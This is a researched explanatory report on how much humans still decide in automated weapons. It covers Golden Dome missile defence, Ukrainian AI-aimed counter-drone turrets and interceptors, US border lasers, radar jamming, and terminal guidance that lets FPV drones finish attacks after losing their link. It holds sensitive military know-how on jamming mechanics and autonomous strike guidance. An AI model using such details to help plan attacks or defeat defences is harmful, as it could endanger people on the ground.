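The newest argument for automatic fire concerns hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have been that fast for decades, but some newer weapons are harder to stop because they can manoeuvre in flight, so a defence cannot work out early where they will land. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that at such speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence.

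American officials admit that they lack interceptors as well as time. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Assistant Secretary Marc Berkowitz said that the American homeland has no defence against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles. Its defence against ballistic missiles is a single layer of ground-based interceptors meant for a small attack, such as one from North Korea. Automatic mode would not help against a missile that no available interceptor can reach.

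The Golden Dome programme, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is supposed to fill the gap. It would connect new sensors and orbiting interceptors with Patriot, Aegis and THAAD, an Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies for the orbiting interceptors and wants to demonstrate them as part of the wider system by 2028.

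Much of this is still a plan. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that a first stage due by 2028 would protect against limited attacks, and the full version would follow by 2035. The article suggests that the first stage could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska with some additions. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Those links would be needed whether or not a person approved each shot.

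Officials have described the human role in different ways. In February 2026 the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that AI would help to "rapidly present options to decision-makers", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). This sounds like a human in the loop. In April General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, promised a "layered, integrated, and automated" shield, Edwards (2026) reports in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*. Major General Mark Piper of the North American Aerospace Defense Command went further. He wanted to replace systems that depend on decisions at human speed with a network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Nobody can approve a decision in milliseconds,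 so if Piper meant the decision to fire, a person could only set the rules beforehand.

In August 2026, Guetlein said operators will be able to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated" (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). He expected them to move towards automation as a battle speeds up. On 14 September he added that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

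These statements describe an adjustable system, and its peacetime setting is little evidence of its wartime one. Patriot crews also had instructions to approve each shot until they faced wartime targets for which approval was too slow. "Fully automated" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a supervisor can still halt an engagement or that nobody can.

At a symposium covered by Defense One (2025), Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, described humans moving from "in the loop" to a supervisory role on the loop. Officials there were less direct and gave no details of how AI would control fire. Wald was speaking for a company, not the government, and Booz Allen later won one of the agreements to develop orbiting interceptors.

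Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who would decide when to give the system more autonomy. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then handle by itself, and which it must refuse. An enemy who learned what triggers the change could try to trigger it. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no rule connecting sensors to weapons in the contracts awarded so far, although the government had already paid for interceptors and launches.

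The need for such a rule differs between parts of the system. An orbiting interceptor can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning, which lasts a few minutes at most, and only if the interceptor's orbit has brought it close enough. If hundreds of missiles were launched together, software would have to match interceptors to targets within seconds, and Gopalaswamy and Dant see no time for a human to decide on each shot. A few warheads coasting through space towards the United States would leave much more time. Human approval is therefore easiest to keep against the limited attacks that the first stage is meant to stop, at least for the ground-based interceptors.

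Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing and rehearsing the rules for orbital interceptors in advance. Their model is Israel's civil defence command, which can sound a public warning seconds after a radar detection with no person involved. This works well for sirens, where a false alarm sends people to a shelter for no reason, but an interceptor launched by mistake might destroy another country's space rocket. Israel also refined its rules during thousands of real attacks, while the operators of an orbital defence would have to rely on theirs in the first real attack.

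## How much do people still decide in shooting down drones?

Stopping a drone means detecting it, identifying it, choosing a weapon, aiming and firing. In the newest systems, software does nearly all the aiming, but in most publicly described cases a person still orders the shot. Many drones are slow enough to give an operator minutes to decide, so money and staffing are as much a reason to automate as time is.

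### From detection to the shot

Radar usually finds a drone first. Microphones can pick up a noisy propeller engine, and cameras, including thermal ones at night, show what the object looks like once the defence knows where to point them. Software or an operator then classifies the object. In Ukraine, this means telling an attack drone from a bird, a friendly aircraft or one of the cheap decoys that Russia launches with its attack drones.

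The choice of weapon depends on the target and the weather. Jammers break a drone's radio link or confuse its satellite navigation, but they are useless against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. A machine gun is cheap but reaches only a kilometre or two. A laser needs only electricity, but its beam has to stay on one point of the drone for some time, and dust and fog weaken it, as GSMinfo's *Лазер на колесах «випалює» дрони просто в небі* explains. An interceptor drone rams its target or explodes beside it, so it must be fast enough to catch it. Missiles and fighter jets can reach higher and faster targets but cost much more.

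| Link in the chain | How far fielded systems automate it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Almost fully | Watch the radar picture and pass it on |
| Classify | Partly: camera software can recognise a drone | Keep track of friendly aircraft and drones |
| Choose a weapon | Little, in the Ukrainian units that reporters have visited | Command posts direct each unit |
| Aim | Almost fully in new turrets, lasers and some interceptor drones | Other gun crews aim by hand |
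| Fire | Possible in some designs | In most accounts, an operator presses a button or orders the strike |

The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) describes how a crew shoots down drones manually. Three soldiers wait in a field with a truck-mounted heavy machine gun, a targeting system and a thermal camera. A command post gives them a drone's direction, altitude and distance. The soldiers then find the drone with their own equipment, allowing for errors in the reported position. The gunner judges how far ahead of it to shoot and has about five seconds to fire as much as he can.

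The crew may fire only within a sector that other people have set to avoid hitting civilians or friendly aircraft. Others have also already decided which drones to send the crew after. People would still make both decisions if software replaced the gunner.

### How large are the attacks?

Russia's main attack drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it now builds as the Geran. Russia launched 2,629 Shaheds in January 2025 and 6,297 in July, according to Adevărul's *De ce a scăzut eficiența apărării antiaeriene a Ucrainei. Explicațiile unui expert*, which cites the Institute for Science and International Security. Ukraine's interception rate fell from about 97% in January to 83% in December. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) puts the December rate at 80% and reports a recovery to 90% in March 2026.

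Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones*. From late summer, many had jet engines. The jet-powered Geran-5 cruises at 450 to 600 km/h, compared with about 180 km/h for the older Geran-2, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures in Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja ma drony odrzutowe, a Ukraina karabin z „komputerowym okiem"*.

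Jet-powered Shaheds are harder to stop because they fly faster. In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 66% of them, compared with 89% of conventional Shaheds, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). In the last week of November it stopped 77% of 1,126 jet drones, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

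These are one side's wartime figures. The November count also includes drones that jammers diverted as well as those Ukraine shot down, and neither count separates automated weapons from hand-aimed ones, so they cannot show how much automation helped. Ukraine announced a dozen automated turrets in Kyiv in October, shortly before the rate against jet drones improved, but a dozen short-range guns could hardly have caused a national change. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) gives better use of interceptor drones as the likely reason, though Ukraine has not confirmed this. In early October the Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said fighter pilots were still doing most of the work against jet drones, according to Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*.

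### What does the operator approve?

In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described an automated gun turret that more than ten frontline units were using. It detects and tracks a drone and calculates its path. Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026) quotes him as saying that the operator "only needs to confirm the kill with the press of a button". This keeps a human in the loop, although "only needs to" suggests that he expects the approval to take little work.

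Accounts of Sky Sentinel, the turret that guards bridges and other sites in Kyiv, are less consistent. It receives a target from radar, finds it with its own camera, predicts its path and aims a heavy machine gun ahead of it. The developers say the turret then opens fire by itself, according to РБК-Україна's *У Києві працюють понад 12 турелей Sky Sentinel*. UNITED24 Media, a state-run outlet that also relies on the developers, writes that the operator "simply monitors the system". ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»* describes the turret as working "without any human intervention" but, a few paragraphs later, as needing a person's authorisation to fire.

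BBC News Ukraine journalists who visited several of the Kyiv turrets reported that the operator sits tens of kilometres away and confirms the shot with one press of a button (republished as Інше ТВ's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога*, 2026). A representative of Carmine Sky, the private company that deployed the turrets, told them that the gun is fully robotic and needs no operator, then added that an operator controls it remotely. He seems to have meant that nobody has to stand beside the gun, which may explain some of the contradictions elsewhere.

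The BBC account deserves the most weight because it describes the turrets in use, while the developers described what their product can do. The turrets in Kyiv therefore probably have a human in the loop. But the operator was not at the gun with the reporters, so they could not see how carefully operators look before pressing the button.

An operator has little time to examine a target within the gun's range. Carmine Sky gives the effective range as 2 km, which a Geran-5 flying at 600 km/h covers in 12 seconds. Ihnat puts it at about 1 km, which leaves 6 seconds, and the company admits that fog can cut it to 500 metres, which leaves 3. An operator who first considered the target at that point would have only nominal control.

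However, a drone heading for Kyiv has usually flown over much of Ukraine first, so radar crews and command posts can identify it long before it comes within range of a turret. The operator who presses the button is then confirming a judgement that other people had much longer to make. That is reasonable if the gun is definitely aiming at the object they were tracking. The remaining danger is that the gun is aiming at another object nearby, and the operator has only a few seconds to notice.

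Interceptor drones can also automate most of an interception while leaving the choice of target to a person. In June 2026 Fedorov announced one that automates 95% of the process, from launch to impact, and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. Censor.NET reported his announcement under the title *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, but in Fedorov's description, the operator watches the targets move, selects one and orders the strike. The drone then flies to the target, recognises it and locks on.

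The Octopus interceptor may operate with less human control. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine's experience, describes it as a drone designed to detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. That description covers the design but not how crews launch it. An operator who sends an Octopus after a particular Shahed is in the loop, but one who sends it to attack any drones it finds has only authorised the attacks in advance.

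According to Cook (2026), in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*, a presidential adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, reported Ukraine's first laser kill in November 2026. He said that a laser called Blysk, also from Carmine Sky, had destroyed a jet-powered Shahed near an infrastructure site. Here too, the announcement did not establish who had ordered the laser to fire.

### Why money and staff favour automation

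On the night of 5–6 November, Russia launched 227 drones over 14 hours, an average of one every 3.7 minutes across the whole country, according to UA.News' *Air defense forces shot down 196 Russian drones during a nighttime attack*. The drones came from several directions and no doubt in clusters, but Ukraine as a whole had time for a person to consider each one. Having a competent crew with a suitable weapon in the right place is much harder than finding that time.

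Cheap weapons make this worse. UNITED24 Media puts the price of a Sky Sentinel turret at about $150,000 and that of a jet-powered Shahed at $100,000 to $200,000. The turret's price looks right, since РБК-Україна reports that a public appeal raised about $3.3 million for 22 turrets. A turret can shoot again the next night, while a Patriot missile costs millions of dollars and can be used only once. But a missile battery protects a wide area with one crew, while a machine-gun turret protects only what is close to it.

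The developers think a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. Thirty turrets would cover at most 377 square kilometres if each reaches 2 km, or 94 if each reaches 1 km, the figure Ihnat gives. A defence built from cheap guns therefore needs many of them, and somebody has to operate each one.

An army might automate its guns so that it needs fewer people, even if every drone flew slowly. Ukraine's air defence forces are 25% short of people, according to Первак in *У Повітряних сил ЗСУ розповіли, чи є зараз дефіцит кадрів*. As an illustration, a city with 20 guns and three-person crews working three shifts a day would need 180 people. If one remote operator could watch five turrets, the city would need 12 operators, plus technicians to load and repair the guns.

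Skilled crews are scarce too. According to *170 of more than 300 Air Force drone interceptor crews*, another Censor.NET report, Air Force deputy commander Pavlo Yelizarov reviewed more than 300 of its interceptor-drone crews and found that 66 had each shot down more than ten Shaheds in a year, while 170 had shot down none. He concluded that Ukraine has enough resources and needs to use them better. Some of the 170 may have been stationed where few drones flew, but poor training is also a likely cause. A Ukrainian sergeant major in Adevărul's article complains that many soldiers get only two weeks of training.

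In the same article, Taras Chmut, who runs a Ukrainian charity that equips the army, argues that manufacturers should stop designing for experts because hardly any are left. Software that aims the gun is a good solution because it makes a novice about as accurate as a veteran, and a person can still decide whether to fire.

People are more likely to lose control because of the staffing plan. Assigning one operator to five turrets means the city needs far fewer operators on a quiet night, but on a bad one all five turrets may find targets at once. Each turret would still wait for approval, and the operator would have to approve five shots in the seconds meant for one. The army could restore that time by adding operators, but it would lose the staff savings that made the turrets attractive.

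### LOCUST and the American memo

The United States faces far fewer drones, and hardly any of those at home carry explosives. Breaking Defense (2026) reports 230 unauthorised flights over American military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 the year after. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to coordinate the response. The task force reports to his deputy, according to its founding memo, reproduced in Small Wars Journal.

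LOCUST, a laser made by the American company AeroVironment, uses optics to track a drone and hold the beam on one part of it until something vital overheats. Operators still take part, at least in tests. AeroVironment says that sailors with less than an hour's training fired it from an aircraft carrier in a demonstration and hit their targets. The fact that they quickly learned to fire it is little evidence of how well they could identify an unfamiliar aircraft.

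In late August 2026 the US military used the LOCUST laser to shoot down three Mexican cartel drones in Texas (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). The total reached 11 over ten days, according to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. The Army said drone activity fell 75%, but officers admitted that smugglers changing their routes could account for part of the fall. At about one drone a day, the military has no shortage of time or operators that would justify automatic fire.

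Hegseth then sought to get such equipment to bases faster. A memo he signed on 28 September requires officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone requests as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). An official who refuses a request must send the task force a written explanation. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a significant change creates a new risk.

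The memo leaves the existing rules for operational use unchanged, according to the Pentagon's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A soldier therefore needs the same authority as before to fire at a drone. A corrected copy dated 5 November did not alter this. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrections mainly removed references to a deputy general counsel and changed where completed legal reviews go. Officials are to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

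The memo could affect how much control people have, though it does not order them out of the loop. The safety and legal reviews give officials a chance to ask what the operator sees and how the system avoids friendly drones. A short deadline and a duty to justify every refusal make it harder for officials to say no because of a doubt that nobody can yet prove. But according to ExecutiveGov, the memo also includes the principle that delivering a system succeeds only if operators have the training and permissions to use it lawfully and safely.

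### Friendly drones, airliners and people below

The clearest mistakes on record happened at the American border. In February 2026 the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to US Customs and Border Protection. *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) cites the agencies' joint statement, which called the drone a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the border agency had not told the Pentagon its drone would be in the area, and that the same laser system had recently targeted a party balloon someone had mistaken for a cartel drone.

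The crew lacked information, and without it an operator could have watched the drone for ten minutes and still fired. A notice from one agency to the other would have done more for human control than an extra approval step. There is no sign that the crew was fighting off a swarm or that the laser chose the target by itself.

In October Ihnat said artificial intelligence had "eliminated human error" in Ukraine's turrets, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. That may be roughly true of aiming, but people can still misidentify a target as a Shahed, and a more accurate gun is then more likely to hit it. Such mistakes matter particularly to Ukrainian fighter pilots. A shortage of missiles forces them to attack drones with cannon at close range, where Báo Mới notes that fire from the ground could hit them.

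Even counter-drone systems that don't shoot call for caution around civil aircraft, because jamming can disrupt airliners' communications and satellite navigation. For this reason, five American departments agreed in November 2026 to have the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) review new counter-drone systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. Earlier that year, the FAA had halted flights around El Paso for more than seven hours because a laser was used near Fort Bliss. The FAA later tested the lasers with the military and concluded that they did not increase the risk to air travellers.

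In Kyiv the danger is mostly to people on the ground. The BBC journalists had only a couple of seconds to run for cover before the turret started firing at 750 to 850 rounds a minute. Rounds that miss fall back down, and so do the drones. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian reserve officer, warns in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that a warhead can explode at window height as the wreckage falls. A person might hold fire until a drone has passed an apartment block, but there may be no better moment to shoot at a jet drone that is a few seconds from a bridge.

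### Does an uncrewed target need less human control?

The case for requiring less human approval is that destroying a drone kills nobody aboard, while letting one through may kill people on the ground. The Cipher Brief's article argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a saturation attack may lead to more military and civilian deaths than letting a supervised system fire within preset rules. It recommends keeping human approval for slower decisions with higher stakes. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots similarly treated Iron Dome and Phalanx, which attack munitions, as less troubling than weapons that attack people.

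A defence system classifies a target as a drone from a radar track or a camera image, and the classification may be wrong. A rule that allows automatic fire at uncrewed targets therefore allows automatic fire at anything the system classifies as a drone.

A rough calculation shows when that is worth the risk. Suppose that waiting for approval lets an extra share *a* of drones get through, and that each of those kills *k* people on average. Suppose also that automatic fire hits a crewed aircraft in a share *b* of engagements, that a human check would have prevented a share *c* of these mistakes, and that each one kills *n* people. Automatic fire then saves lives overall if

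a × k > b × c × n

If *a* is 5%, *k* is 0.2, *c* is one half and *n* is 150, for an airliner, automatic fire is better only if it hits an airliner less than once in 7,500 engagements. These values are invented, but the comparison between places does not depend on them. Ukraine closed its skies to civil flights in 2022, so *b* is close to zero for airliners, and the drones attacking it carry explosives. At the Texas border, *k* is close to zero because a smuggler's drone that escapes will seldom kill anyone, and airliners use an airport nearby. It could be reasonable to let the same turret fire by itself over Kyiv during an attack but require approval for every shot near El Paso.

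The formula leaves out bystanders. A human check protects them only if the operator can see them, and an operator tens of kilometres away, watching a picture of the sky, probably cannot. People protect bystanders better by choosing where to put the gun, preventing it from firing at low angles over houses, and sounding the alarm early enough for everyone to get inside.

An uncrewed target can justify dropping human approval for each shot, but only where people have first cleared the area of crewed aircraft and bystanders as far as they can. They also need to keep checking that it stays clear. If a friendly pilot chases a Shahed drone into a firing sector that was safe earlier, the turret will fire on the plane unless an operator stops it or someone has given it a way to recognise the aircraft.

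## How does electronic warfare take people out of the loop?

Electronic warfare is the use of electromagnetic energy, mostly radio and radar signals, to attack an enemy and control the spectrum, the range of frequencies that both sides' equipment has to share. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides it into three parts. Electronic attack denies the enemy use of the spectrum, for instance by jamming. Electronic protection keeps a force's own access to the spectrum, and electronic support identifies and catalogues signals.

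Electronic warfare reduces the human role in two ways. Jammers have to respond to radar signals far faster than their crews can react, so software controls the response. Jamming also cuts the radio link between a strike drone and its pilot, so the drone has to finish the attack alone.

### How a jammer answers a radar

A radar sends out pulses and times their echoes. Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, a talk by a specialist in AI for electronic warfare, explains that a radio jammer overpowers a transmission while a radar jammer tries to confuse the returning echo. Many military aircraft carry a radar jammer to protect themselves. It typically works like this:

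1. A receiver picks up a pulse and measures its frequency, length, strength and direction.
2. Software sorts the pulses by source, because signals from many radars arrive mixed together.
3. The software compares each source with a library of known radars, which the US Air Force calls a mission data file.
4. If the source matches a threat, the software looks up a countermeasure that specialists have stored for it.
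5. The jammer transmits, and the receiver checks whether the radar changes its behaviour.

No person could transmit the false echoes by hand. Radar signals travel at the speed of light, c, so a false echo that leaves the aircraft t seconds after the real one seems to come from ct/2 further away. A delay of one microsecond adds 150 metres. Jammers often start with almost no delay and lengthen it gradually, so that the radar follows the false echo away from the aircraft. A person who took a fifth of a second to press a button would put the false echo 30,000 km too far away. Haigh says such systems make decisions in milliseconds or less.

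The decision to start jamming a particular radar is slower than the response to each of its pulses. A missile flying at 900 m/s from a battery 30 km away takes about 33 seconds to arrive, which may be long enough for a crew to approve the jamming if they are not too busy flying. A person can therefore be in the loop for the decision to jam each radar, even though software responds to the individual pulses.

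The US Air Force's new system for the F-15 fighter, EPAWSS, warns the crew of a threatening radar, identifies and locates it, and can respond with jamming or decoys. *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes these functions but does not specify whether the crew approves each response or sets the system to respond by itself.

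### When the signal is missing from the library

A library helps only against radars that somebody has already studied. For unfamiliar signals, some older American aircraft, such as the Navy's Growler and the Marines' Prowler, relied on electronic warfare officers, who could analyse a signal in flight and work out a way to jam it, according to The National Interest. The results depended on the officer's skill, and most aircraft had no such officer.

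DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to automate this work. Its BLADE programme targeted radio links, including the phones that set off roadside bombs. The programme dates from July 2010, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology to automatically jam enemy adaptive* (2010). A second programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, followed in 2012. DARPA wanted software that could isolate an unknown radar signal, work out what threat the radar posed, create and transmit a countermeasure, and judge from the radar's reaction whether the countermeasure had worked.

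BLADE got as far as flight tests. In 2016 the contractor, Lockheed Martin, said the system had countered new radio threats "in minutes, not months" (RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016)). That would be much faster than sending a recording to a laboratory, but it may still be too slow for a pilot, since Haigh has warned that new emitters can kill in less than a minute (quoted in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum*).

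Software in that position has very little data to learn from. A modern transceiver has more than 1,000 settings, and the aircraft may not survive long enough to try many of them. Haigh's answer is to combine data with what engineers already know about physics and radar. The system tries a few countermeasures and estimates how well the others would work. Engineers can also train a large neural network before the mission and retrain only its last layer in flight, which takes far less data and computing power than retraining the whole network.

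With a library, a specialist picked the countermeasure in advance and others could test it. A learning system may transmit something no one has reviewed, and its model may have changed since the last test. Haigh concludes that testers should check the learning process instead of the finished model. This is sensible but hard, because testers have to show that the system will learn acceptable responses from signals they cannot foresee.

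### What is in service

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows software learning to recognise signals, but not inventing countermeasures in combat. Deepwave (2026), an American supplier, says it helped build a system that the US Air National Guard has deployed on F-16s to identify and prioritise threats. According to Lockheed Martin's account, relayed by Lenta.ru's *Работу F-35 c боевым ИИ оценили по С-300* (2026), an AI model on an F-35 resolved ambiguous radar identifications during a test flight over Nevada and helped the pilot decide sooner. The pilot still made the decision, with better information.

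Soha's *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển* reports that L3Harris and Shield AI announced a test flight of a system that they say detects, analyses and responds to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. In the response it describes, the software flew the aircraft and redirected the drones behind it to a safer area. This is useful autonomy, but it does not show that the software chose by itself whom to jam. L3Harris (2026) has promised further demonstrations that combine its jamming payload with other systems.

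Militaries keep the details of their jammers secret, so a more capable system could be in service without outsiders knowing. However, the published test results for EPAWSS suggest that even conventional jamming should be viewed with caution. DOT&E judged the system effective in the conditions it could test, but said its performance in modern combat was unknown because American test ranges cannot reproduce current threats. The Air Force also failed to collect data on how the same aircraft performed without EPAWSS.

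Much of the recent progress has been in helping people update the libraries faster. A jamming pod called Angry Kitten, originally built to simulate the enemy in training, lets government programmers change its response in days instead of waiting months for a contractor, according to DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026). The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing aims to spot a change in an enemy's methods, write a software fix and send it out within three hours, its commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*.

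The best argument for systems that learn in flight is that a three-hour update would protect the next aircraft to fly, but not the one that first meets the new radar. Haigh blames institutional barriers for the slow adoption of in-flight learning, according to JED's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026). Elsewhere, she complains that too many people say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, and reasonably points out that simpler algorithms already make some of them. But a system that changes after delivery is hard to test, which is a reason for caution as well as a barrier to adoption.

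### What people still set

Specialists write the mission data. For EPAWSS, the Air Force's 36th Electronic Warfare Squadron studies intelligence on enemy radars and missiles, builds the data files and keeps them updated (Canales, 2025, *Crows drive EPAWSS readiness in USAFE*). DOT&E found the software for assembling the files hard to use and too slow, and the squadron had reported 20 deficiencies in it.

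An error in these files can waste a jamming signal or cause an aircraft to misidentify an ally. Mission data helps an F-35 tell friend from foe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. If the data mislabels a friendly radar, a pilot who carefully approves every shot may still approve firing on an ally.

Commanders also decide which frequencies are off limits. American forces use a restricted frequency list, which protects distress channels, friendly units' radios and enemy signals that intelligence officers want to keep listening to. Software can obey such a list at any speed, but the list must be current. Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who is quoted in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging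 AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Finally, somebody has to permit the jammer to transmit. Laurence Mixon, a senior civilian in the US Army's electronic warfare office, warned that "once you emit, you are a target" (Breaking Defense's *Army will seek new airborne jammer, lightweight ground EW in 2026* (2025)). A jammer may hide an aircraft from one radar while revealing it to every receiver in the area. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the mission, and a commander can judge it much better before an attack than during one.

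In all these cases, people authorise the action in advance, as Aegis crews do when they write rules for their ships. This is easier to accept for jamming than for missiles because the effect of jamming usually ends when the jammer stops. The effect can last longer if an aircraft needs the signal at that moment, such as an airliner on its approach or a drone carrying a bomb.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

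Most small strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming the control channel stops the pilot from steering. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a drone tends to lose its link in the last seconds of its approach. Larger jammers with their own generators block much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also cut the link when a drone descends.

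Some manufacturers respond by making the link harder to jam. The American company Skydio had trouble in Ukraine with an older reconnaissance drone that used fixed frequencies, and its newer model resists jamming better. This keeps the pilot connected, but the enemy can use more power or a better jammer, and hills can still block the signal.

The other common response to jamming is terminal guidance, which the pilot switches on before losing the link. CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian system, the VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while monitoring interference on the link. If the drone enters a jammed area on the way, the pilot can set it to hold its height, speed and direction until it gets through.

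Near the target, the pilot searches the video, confirms what to hit and locks on. From then until impact, the onboard computer compares each new camera image with the one before, finds where the target has moved, and steers the drone towards it. The drone continues its attack even if the link to the pilot fails, but while the link works, the pilot can still adjust the aim, perhaps towards a thinner part of a tank's armour.

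Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video that shows how brief the pilot's role can be. After the signal drops several times, the screen shows that the drone is awaiting confirmation of a target. About six seconds later, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the pilot does nothing more.

The range of the lock determines how long the drone flies alone. One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, covers the last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. At 100 km/h, that takes 14 to 18 seconds. CSIS reports that another kit, ZIR, locks on from 1 km and works autonomously up to 3 km away. At the same speed, 3 km takes nearly two minutes, long enough that a person could walk into the blast area well after the pilot can no longer intervene.

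### Does terminal guidance hit more often?

All the published estimates indicate that it does, by a large margin, but none comes from a controlled trial. The CSIS figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters other figures in 2024, which The Christian Science Monitor reported. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, described preliminary results from one brigade.

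| Source of the figures | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews by CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Several interviewees agreed on the figures |
| Ukrainian official, via The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | The second figure was a prediction |
| Azhnyuk, via the Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Maker's claim about one brigade |

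The gain from guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. By the official's figures, guidance would make a new pilot eight times as likely to hit, but a pilot in one of the better units only 1.6 times as likely. CSIS also says highly skilled pilots achieve hit rates of 30 to 50% by hand. If units gave the new drones to their best pilots first, simply comparing hit rates with and without guidance would exaggerate the software's effect.

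Jamming also accounts for only part of the gain. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres, so guidance would help against that truck even without jamming. It also spares the pilot the most difficult part of the flying. A "hit" can be imprecise, since the interviewees expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be good enough against a trench, but it puts people nearby at risk.

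Armies still have reason to buy these systems even if the real gain is much smaller. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning* gives the price of a drone with a TFL-1 as $448. If an ordinary drone costs $400, the guidance pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by 12%, say from 50% to 56%. At the midpoints of the CSIS hit-rate ranges, the cost per hit would fall from about $2,700 to about $600.

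Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. Even if all of them arrived, they would have been only about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

### Following a target or choosing one

The pilot of a locked drone has approved its particular target and so is in the loop, like the AMRAAM pilot, although CSIS writes that the drone proceeds "without a human in the loop". Once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

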